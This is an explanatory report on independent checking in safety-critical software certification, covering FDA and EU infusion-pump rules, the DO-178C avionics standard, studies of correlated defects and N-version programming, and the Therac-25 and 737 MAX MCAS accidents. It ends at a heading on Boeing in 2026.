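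The FDA acknowledges the limits of this approach. Its page on pump software safety says that examining a development process gives "only indirect insight" into the software's quality, and that comprehensive testing is beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. A modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code. In 2010 the agency offered to analyse pump makers' code before they applied, but makers did not have to accept.

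In addition to the usual documents, the 2014 guidance recommends that pump makers provide static analysis of all the pump's software, in which a program searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it, and a safety assurance case, the kind of structured argument that Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct for DO-178C. A pump maker might claim that a keypad error cannot cause an overdose, argue that every known cause of such an error has a safeguard, and cite the tests of each safeguard. The FDA also suggests a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete, and its reviewers compare the whole case with accident reports from pumps in use. These are recommendations, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way.

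### The European route

Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that controls a device is in the same risk class as the device. An infusion pump that could deliver drugs in a hazardous way is in class IIb, the second highest. If the pump also measures the patient's blood sugar and sets the insulin dose itself, it is in class III.

The regulation has a separate rule for software sold on its own. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most such software therefore needs assessment by a notified body.

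For a class IIb pump, the notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical file of at least one representative device from each group of similar products. The file describes how the maker developed the software and typically summarizes the test results, but it need not include the source code. For a new pump that delivers medicines, a panel of outside experts may also give an opinion on the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

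The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which gives that body a reason to be lenient. The regulation tries to counter this. A notified body cannot design devices or advise makers on them, and its assessors' pay cannot depend on their findings. A maker cannot apply to two notified bodies at once and must disclose earlier refusals. Lead auditors generally have to switch to a different maker after three years.

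Before designating a notified body, the national authority assesses it jointly with experts from the European Commission and other member states. The authority then monitors the body at least once a year and reviews a sample of the body's assessments. The notified body audits the maker every year and must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Unannounced visits became more important after 2010, when French inspectors found that the company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a notified body's certificate.

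### What happened to the independent design reviewer?

From 1997, US rules required every design review to include someone who did "not have direct responsibility for the design stage being reviewed". This reviewer could be a close colleague of the people who had done the work.

On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced most of those rules with ISO 13485, a quality-management standard that many other regulators already used. The FDA mainly wanted to save manufacturers from complying with two similar systems. Under ISO 13485, a design review must include representatives of the functions concerned with the design stage under review, along with other specialists. The engineers who designed a keypad could serve as those reviewers themselves.

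Several companies and organisations noticed the difference when the FDA consulted on the change. *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which contains the agency's reply, confirmed that the explicit requirement for an independent reviewer had been removed. The FDA said that manufacturers could now weigh staffing against "the important contribution of independent review" and choose whom to include. It also said that a successful quality system would need an approach to design review similar to the previous one.

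The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *FDA Final Rule Harmonizes Medical Device Quality System Regulation* that independent reviewers are no longer expressly required but "remain strongly encouraged". In its reply, the FDA praises independent review but lets the manufacturer decide whether to use it, which is a little weaker than strong encouragement. Tartal's FDA training slides, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, describe the reviewers only as "an appropriate team".

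Other standards do require some independence. ISO 13485 requires managers to give the people who verify work the independence they need, and it forbids internal auditors to audit their own work. The electrical safety standard that the FDA recommends for pumps also requires the person in charge of validation to be independent of the design team. These requirements leave a gap in independence at the design stage, when the pump is still on paper and a fault like key bounce would be cheapest to fix.

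The new rule also lets FDA inspectors read makers' internal audit reports, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule had exempted. Some makers warned that these reports might become less complete or less useful. The FDA replied that other countries' regulators could already read them. The change lets inspectors learn more about how a maker checks its own work, as long as the people writing the reports stay candid.

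### How does this compare with avionics?

| | Avionics, level A | Infusion pump, US | Infusion pump, EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks inside the company | Someone other than the author, for 30 of 71 objectives | Reviewers the maker chooses | Reviewers the maker chooses |
| Who checks from outside | FAA staff, or designees who may work for the maker | FDA reviewers and inspectors | A notified body the maker pays |
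| What the outside checker reads | Samples of all the work, including code, during development | The submission, after development | The quality system and a technical file |
| How much testing the rules prescribe | Tests of every requirement, with MC/DC | Unit, integration and system tests, with no fixed coverage | Unit, integration and system tests, with no fixed coverage |

Aviation and medical-device certification differ most in testing. A team building level A aviation software must keep testing until its tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). IEC 62304 has no such requirement, even for class C software. The FDA's 2002 guidance describes several measures of structural coverage but lets the manufacturer choose one that suits the risk. Two pumps in the same class can therefore have undergone very different amounts of testing.

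*Medical device regulation efforts for mHealth apps* (2021), an experience report on two health apps that followed the class B approach, notes that verification and validation documents can stay in draft until the final release. An FAA auditor would normally ask to see reviewed requirements and code halfway through development. Records that a team completes at the end may be accurate, but they are weaker evidence that checking influenced the design.

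However, medical reviewers see more evidence about the device in use. They read studies of nurses working with the pump, and sometimes clinical data, while DO-178C takes the system requirements as given. Medical regulators in Europe and elsewhere also rely on outside auditors whom makers pay. The FDA accepts some private organisations' audits in place of its own routine inspections, under a programme it shares with four other countries.

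### Recalls and inherited weaknesses

Software caused about 8% of medical-device recalls from 1992 to 1998, according to the FDA, and about 15% from 2006 to 2011. The later figure is based on counts in a 2013 paper. *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh et al., 2013) attributed 1,210 of 5,294 US recalls, or 23%, to computer failures, and nearly two-thirds of those to software. The two counts used different methods, and devices contained far more software by the later period, so the increase does not show that software became less reliable.

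The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were in the most serious class, in which use of the device will probably cause serious harm or death. US healthcare facilities had about two million pumps in 2006, so there was roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps. This rate is only a rough guide because some reports concern user error or pumps in homes, and many incidents go unreported. The FDA listed software defects among the most common problems but gave no separate count of them.

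Critics of the 510(k) route argue that it lets weaknesses pass from one device to the next. A maker compares its new pump with an older one, called the predicate, which may itself have been compared with a still older pump. Nobody has to show that the first pump was safe by modern standards. Even a recalled device can serve as a predicate, unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it. Reused software can also carry faults from one device to the next, as it did in the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s.

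In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process was not designed to establish safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it. The FDA disagreed. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) found that 80 of 113 high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71%, involved devices cleared through 510(k), while 21 involved devices that had gone through the stricter premarket approval process. Because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year through 510(k) and grants premarket approval to only a few dozen new ones, the 71% does not show that a cleared device is more likely to fail than an approved one.

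The FDA's best defence against a flawed predicate is that its reviewers read the same software documents whether or not the predicate was sound. A weakness is most likely to survive if it is also missing from those documents, for instance because the maker copied its list of hazards from the older pump. The safety case that the FDA recommends for infusion pumps addresses this directly, since the maker has to argue that its own pump is safe as well as compare it with another. For devices in general, the FDA proposed guidance in 2023 advising makers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed that guidance as "under construction".

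## How many defects does a second person catch?

Certification relies on a second person to notice defects that the writer of a requirement or program overlooked. Experiments since the 1970s have measured how many defects a second person finds. They have also tested the stronger assumption that two people working separately will miss different defects.

### Reading code and running it

The best-known method of reviewing code comes from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a team of about four people: the designer, the programmer, a tester and a moderator who runs the meeting. Everyone studies the material beforehand. At the meeting, one of them, usually the programmer, explains it piece by piece while the others look for errors. They cover about 150 lines of code an hour and meet for no more than two hours at a time.

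The insurer Aetna inspected the design and code of a program of 4,439 statements and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Tests of the program's parts found another eight per thousand. Acceptance testing and six months of use found none, so Fagan credited the inspections with finding 82% of the errors. Any errors that nobody found would lower that share. The figure also comes from only one program and reflects the work of a whole team, including the program's authors.

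Fagan thought the meeting found far more errors than the reading beforehand. Others later doubted that reviewers need to meet. In a 1997 survey described in Communications of the ACM, Bruce Hungerford found studies in which meetings delayed projects by an average of two weeks. If reviewers can work just as well apart, the value of adding another depends on how much their findings overlap.

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared individual checkers under controlled conditions. Their 74 participants were 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. The researchers used four small programs with 34 known faults, some left by the original programmers and some planted. Each participant checked three of the programs, using a different technique on each:

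- **Code reading:** work out from the code what the program does, then compare that with the specification.
- **Functional testing:** write tests from the specification, without seeing the code.
- **Structural testing:** write tests from the code until they have run every statement, and only then see the specification.

Among the professionals, code readers found on average 16 percentage points more of the faults than testers, even though most of the professionals were used to functional testing. Functional testers found 11 points more than structural testers. The students' results were less clear. In one group, readers and functional testers did equally well and both beat the structural testers, while in the other group no technique stood out. Structural testing's poor results support DO-178C's rule that testers write tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards.

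The techniques also tended to find different faults. Readers found more interface faults, in which one part of a program uses another incorrectly, while functional testers found more control faults, which make the program follow the wrong path. Functional testers were the worst at estimating what share of the faults they had found, so a tester's confidence is weak evidence that few faults remain.

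### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Some designers go further than having a second person read the code and use N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, computers run all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version failed on one input in a thousand and the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The aviation guidance that lets designers build two devices to level B instead of one to level A depends on similar reasoning.

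In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such failures are independent. They asked nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program. It had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions (such as whether a group of echoes fits inside a circle of a given size) and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The task came from an aerospace company, and an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification. The students knew not to discuss the work with one another, and the researchers answered their questions by email.

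Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of another program that had been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Since each input represented an unusual event on the radar, they estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about 20 years of use.

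Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Individual pairs of programs could be much worse. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on the same 323, so the second could never have supplied the right answer when the first was wrong. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably have had none in common.

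About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot to check for one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification. In a questionnaire, the student programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

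A majority vote among three of the programs still failed far less often than a single program, on average about 40 times in a million compared with 700. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity*.

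### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics said that the students had worked casually and that 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs first, and that the 200 tests only determined which programs entered the experiment. The students' programs were much more reliable than those from the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. More testing might not have removed the shared faults. In a study of eight versions of another program, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused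 shared failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

Avizienis and his colleagues also pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical. But a count of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. Knight and Leveson had found that different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input. Avizienis's team at UCLA had not published the data needed to test for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms in detail, so the six programs had much less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's 27.

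Another objection was that the experiment used students and programs of only a few hundred lines. This is fair, although it applies to the UCLA work too. It means that nobody can use the figure of 1,255 to predict how often two professional teams would fail together on a flight computer. But experience did not obviously help. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with no professional experience.

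A larger group, led by NASA's Dave Eckhardt and including one of the critics, later tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, this experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also ruled out independence. The critics had no measurements showing that stricter methods would restore independence.

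Knight and Leveson concluded that, for their problem, failures were not independent, and that nobody should rely on a safety calculation that assumes they are. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Aviation guidance takes a similar position. The 1992 edition of DO-178 allowed a maker to offer separately written versions in place of some standard checks if the maker demonstrated the benefit it claimed. The issue has come up again because AI can now write extra versions cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program. This will help only to the extent that the AI's mistakes differ between versions.

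### Why separate checkers miss the same defects

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written programs fail together even if the programmers never talked to each other or learned from the same teachers, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to people looking for defects in a single program.

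Let *t(x)* be the probability that a checker misses a defect of type *x*. It is close to 0 for a defect that almost everyone notices and close to 1 for one that almost nobody does. The argument has four steps:

1. A checker misses a randomly chosen defect with probability mean(*t*), the average of *t(x)* over all the defects.
2. Two checkers work separately and never communicate. For a defect of a given type *x*, their misses are independent, so both miss it with probability *t(x)* × *t(x)*, or *t(x)*².
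3. For a randomly chosen defect, the probability that both miss it is therefore the average of these squares, mean(*t*²).
4. The variance of *t*, which measures how much difficulty differs between defects, equals mean(*t*²) − mean(*t*)². Rearranging gives:

**P(both miss) = mean(*t*)² + variance(*t*)**

The first term is the product of the two checkers' average miss rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every defect is equally hard to find. So whenever difficulty varies, the share of defects that two checkers of the same kind both miss is larger than that product, even if they work entirely separately.

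Suppose a program has 1,000 defects. Each checker has a 5% chance of missing any given one of 800 defects, and an 80% chance of missing any given one of the other 200.

| | Easy defects | Hard defects | All defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the program | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Left after one checker | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Left after two checkers | 2 | 128 | 130 |

Each checker misses 20% of the defects on average. 130 defects (13%) get past both checkers, compared with the 40 (4%) that multiplying 20% by 20% would give. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of *t*.

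The second checker would have found 80% of the defects in a fresh program, but finds only 70 of the 200 that the first one left, or 35%, because the first has already removed nearly all the easy ones. A third checker of the same kind would find fewer than 30 of the remaining 130.

In a real project, nobody knows *t(x)*. Estimating it would take many checkers and a complete list of the defects, and a team with such a list would fix them. A regulator therefore cannot use the model to calculate how many defects remain after two reviews. But the model shows that multiplying the reviewers' miss rates underestimates the share of defects both miss, and that the error can be large.

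### Checkers who use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone finds the same things difficult. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If one checker uses method A and the other uses method B, each method has its own miss probabilities, and the formula becomes:

**P(both miss) = mean(*t*_A) × mean(*t*_B) + covariance(*t*_A, *t*_B)**

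The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same defects and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. When it is negative, the pair catches more defects than it would if the methods missed defects independently.

In the example above, we could replace the second checker with someone who uses a different method and misses 24% of the easy defects but only 4% of the hard ones. This person also misses 20% on average, so is no better alone. But the first checker leaves 40 easy defects and 160 hard ones, and the new checker misses about 10 of those easy ones and 6 of those hard ones. Together they miss about 16 defects in 1,000, compared with 130 for two checkers of the same kind.

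Littlewood and colleagues looked for this effect in data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained students either to read the code or to test it, and had planted 16 faults from real signalling projects in two programs. The 27 code readers in the analysis missed an average of 43% of the faults, and the 36 testers missed 48%.

| Pair of checkers | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, estimated from the data |
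| --- | --- | --- |
| Two code readers | 18% | 24% |
| Two testers | 23% | 31% |
| One reader and one tester | 21% | 19% |

Testers caught fewer faults than readers on average, but a reader and a tester together caught more than two readers did, probably because the two groups tended to miss different faults. Readers missed 70% of the faults in the labels that describe a train's route over the track, while testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%.

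These are estimates from a small experiment. The researchers calculated the joint misses from how often each group missed each fault, without observing pairs at work. In one of the two programs, a reader and a tester together did clearly better than independence would predict, but in the other they did very slightly worse.

For this reason, a maker cannot simply claim that its two methods complement each other. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify such a claim in advance for a real system. The advice on dividing effort is firmer. If a team has no preference between two rounds of code reading and two rounds of testing, one round of each will leave fewer defects on average. But if one method is much worse, two rounds of the better one may still be the best choice.

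This helps explain how DO-178C could work well with only modest rules on independence. Much of the benefit probably comes from its mixture of reviews, tests and coverage analysis. A medical-device maker that replaces some design review with more testing would lose some of that benefit.

### Information and the freedom to object

The checkers in these experiments worked from specifications that were essentially correct. Basili and Selby deliberately left out faults in requirements, and Knight and Leveson used a specification that others had already corrected. The results therefore do not show how well a second person would catch a wrong requirement, like the one in the altitude alert. A code reader and a tester who both rely on that requirement will almost certainly miss the problem, even though they use different methods. To find it, one of them needs information from outside the document,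 such as a map of airports on high ground or a conversation with a pilot.

Keeping checkers apart can deprive them of that information. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and systems engineers, and that communication is an important defence against wrong requirements. Airbus did use separately written software on the A320, although the aircraft's certification did not depend on it. Both choices are reasonable, because isolation makes engineers less likely to pass on a misunderstanding but also less likely to correct one another's.

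A checker also has to be free to report a defect and insist on a fix. Fagan recommended a moderator from an unrelated project to keep inspections objective, and made the moderator responsible for ensuring that the team resolved every error. He also warned that managers must schedule inspections and repairs like any other work, or teams will neglect them to meet deadlines.

Pressure from a manager can outweigh a checker's skill. A checker who finds 80% of the defects but lets a manager talk them out of half of those gets 40% fixed, which is fewer than a checker who finds 50% and insists on every one. Pressure can also make checkers fail together, because people are most likely to give way over defects that are expensive to fix or found just before a deadline. Two checkers who answer to the same manager will therefore tend to drop the same defects. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, this is equivalent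 to the manager making those defects harder for both checkers to catch, however differently they work. This is a reason to want organisational independence as well as a different person and a different method.

The experiments could not measure this effect, because their participants had nothing to lose by reporting a fault. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study even hoped it would improve testing where they worked. Evidence on pressure has to come from real projects, including some that ended in fatal accidents.

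## What do the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX show about independent checks?

Software contributed to both the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its program contained coding errors, and there is little sign that anyone except its programmer had studied the code before the accidents. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Many people had checked the software involved, and it did what its requirements specified.

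### A radiation machine without its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the patient's skin. For X-ray treatment, the machine fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target, which turned it into X-rays, and a filter then evened them out and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into place. The main danger was that the strong beam would reach a patient with no target or filter in the way.

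Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, as Leveson noted in *Medical Devices*. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) is the fullest account. Leveson and Turner based it on lawsuits and regulators' files, and had to infer much about how AECL developed the software.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam from switching on if the equipment was out of place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer wrote that software over several years, adapting the program for an even older machine and reusing routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the reused routines.

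In March 1983, AECL drew a fault tree for the Therac-25 that left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. AECL assigned "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, but this seems to have covered only hardware faults, and it gave no reason for the number. The analysis therefore left out the most likely way for the machine's main safeguard, its software, to fail.

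### Eight seconds at the keyboard

In March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, which told her that the beam was ready. Leveson and Turner reconstructed what the program was doing meanwhile:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program set a flag meaning that the operator had finished entering data.
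2. One routine chose the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. Because of a coding error, this routine looked for corrections only at the start of those eight seconds. The operator made hers later and had finished before the magnets were ready.
4. A second routine, running at the same time, read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position.
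5. No part of the program compared the beam settings with the turntable position. The flag still meant that data entry was complete, so the operator could switch on an X-ray-strength beam with no target or filter in its path.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks finish. Testers who corrected their entries slowly would not have seen it.

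The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. Later simulations suggested that the actual dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The radiation overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the screen showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to harmless stops and pressed the key to continue. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre began using the machine again on 7 April, and four days later the same error gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The first patient died that summer.

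The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the message at will. AECL reproduced it only after Hager explained how fast the operator had to type.

A different coding error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable's position only if a variable was not zero. During setup, it added one to this variable several hundred times. The variable could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button during one of those passes. AECL fixed the fault by setting the variable to a constant instead of adding to it.

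The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler error. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students began practising on the machine, because beginners made and corrected so many typing mistakes. Each time, the separate circuits kept the beam off, protecting patients from a fault that nobody knew about and no code review had found.

### Who was checking the Therac-25?

AECL mostly tested the whole machine and did little testing of the software's separate parts. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. The FDA had required only a premarket notification (510(k)). After the Tyler accidents, its reviewers asked for a software test plan and found that AECL apparently did not have one.

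Some outsiders saw a problem early. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not make the switch fail. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one in November 1985. AECL redesigned the switches but did not install the device. It claimed to have made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When Yakima had its first overdose that December, staff did not suspect the machine, partly because they believed this claim.

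The device would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose at Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong place. It might not have prevented the deaths in Tyler, where the turntable was in a valid position but the beam was too strong. Either way, the consultant had no power to require it, and the regulator had not enforced its request by the time of the Tyler accidents.

In March 1987, Therac-25 users asked for an independent evaluation of the software. A representative of the manufacturer, AECL, said that this "might not be possible". He also said that two outside experts had reviewed the software, but he could not name them, and he refused to let users see the source code.

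The FDA then made its approval of the repairs conditional on an independent safety analysis, and AECL hired an outside consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the code. The consultant found no path that would lead to an error in the routines that spread the beam and select its energy, but the code was too complex and the time too short for the inspection to give high confidence in those routines. AECL responded well to this uncertain result by adding hardware interlocks for both functions, but it did so after six overdoses.

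### MCAS and its single sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them differently, so the nose tends to rise in some manoeuvres when the aircraft is at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight-control computer. MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

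On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, Indonesian investigators later found. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up with switches on their control columns, and MCAS activated again, more than 20 times in all. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. The US grounded the 737 MAX three days later. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review.

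MCAS acted on the high reading as its requirements specified, so, like the altitude alert, it would have passed tests based on those requirements. The flaw was in the requirements themselves, which is usual. Leveson and Turner noted in 1993 that most computer-related accidents came from requirements errors, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors.

### Four seconds to respond

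The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. Most findings in the team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), concern decisions made before the code was written.

The first was the hazard rating. In normal flight, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as only "major", two grades below catastrophic. For more extreme manoeuvres it chose "hazardous", which allows a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Boeing met that limit partly by assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in such conditions, so the system's own probability of failure could be as high as 10⁻⁴ (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The review team objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not a standard way to show that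 a system is safe enough.

These ratings depended on how quickly pilots would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. But test pilots know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots. The team found no studies supporting the four seconds, and cited a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

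Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would fully correct each before the next. It did not test how much work the whole failure would create for the pilots. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off a stall warning and makes the two pilots' airspeed displays disagree, so they have to deal with several alarms while the nose is dropping.

Boeing had intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but during flight tests it extended the function to low speeds. The stabiliser must move further at low speeds to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Revision C of Boeing's requirements covered high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the certified aircraft used Revision E. The review team found no safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical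 case, so it saw no need for another analysis.

### What the FAA saw

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967. The rule for new versions requires the maker to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as before, so Boeing did not have to reassess them, even though MCAS had made their failure far more dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and recommended changing it so that reviewers also consider existing parts that can affect a new one.

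No single document fully described MCAS. Boeing had revised the older 737's certification papers, so the description was split into parts, and different FAA staff heard about different parts. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that decides on pilot training lacked full information about it.

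Delegation added to the problem. Boeing's designees belonged to an internal unit of about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, 24 of them engineers. The FAA let the unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans at the start, and more later. The agency first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff, then handed those to the unit as well.

Members of Boeing's unit had to try to resolve concerns within the unit before involving FAA specialists. They could ask the FAA some technical questions directly but had to file a summary of the conversation. The review team also reported signs of "undue pressure" on unit members, which the FAA office had found in its own interviews.

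The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, because specialists who fully understood MCAS would have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. This is plausible but hard to prove. If the FAA had simply kept the review of the MCAS safety documents in-house, its engineers would still have been reading an assessment of Revision C. They might also have accepted the four-second response, because it came from the FAA's own guidance, and then the FAA and Boeing would have missed the same problem despite having separate staff and budgets.

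The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, so an audit that checked only compliance would have found little wrong. But according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

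### Independence is not enough

The two cases call for different checks. Another programmer reading the Therac-25's code might have caught the variable that returned to zero, which is a well-known kind of mistake. The race condition would have been harder to spot. Comparing MCAS's code with its requirements would not have exposed its reliance on a single sensor, because the requirements allowed it. Someone had to ask what would happen if the sensor was wrong, and answering that required knowing how the sensor fails, what else happens in the cockpit when it does, and how real pilots respond.

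A checker also needs the power to act on its findings. The Hamilton consultant was independent and well informed but could only make a recommendation. FAA engineers could refuse to certify the 737 MAX but did not know enough about MCAS to see a reason to refuse. Boeing's designees had much better access to the information and formally acted for the FAA, but they worked for a company with a schedule to keep. More formal independence would not have given the consultant authority, the FAA engineers information, or the designees freedom from schedule pressure.

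The repairs to both systems made safety depend less on finding every error. AECL added interlocks that work without the software. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

### The case for delegation

There are strong practical arguments for delegation. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA would have to hire many specialists to replace a unit of 1,500. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form. The review team pointed out that US airlines had only one passenger death in more than ten years under the system that produced the 737 MAX. It concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays engaged and oversees it properly.

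An authority that delegates nearly all the technical work may lose the knowledge it needs to oversee that work. Two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the job, could not have examined much. It makes sense to delegate routine findings, such as whether a seat meets a strength standard, because the criteria are clear and a later audit can catch a mistake. With a new function like MCAS, the hardest part is deciding what the criteria should be, and the authority has good reason to do that itself.

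In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses the missing information and the weak position of designees. The law requires makers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each member of units like Boeing's and give them FAA advisers they can speak to directly. Anyone who interferes with the members' work can face a penalty. The law also limits the FAA's delegation of critical design features until the agency has reviewed the maker's assumptions about how people will behave. How well these measures work depends on whether the FAA has enough experts to use the information it receives.

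### Boeing's position in 2026

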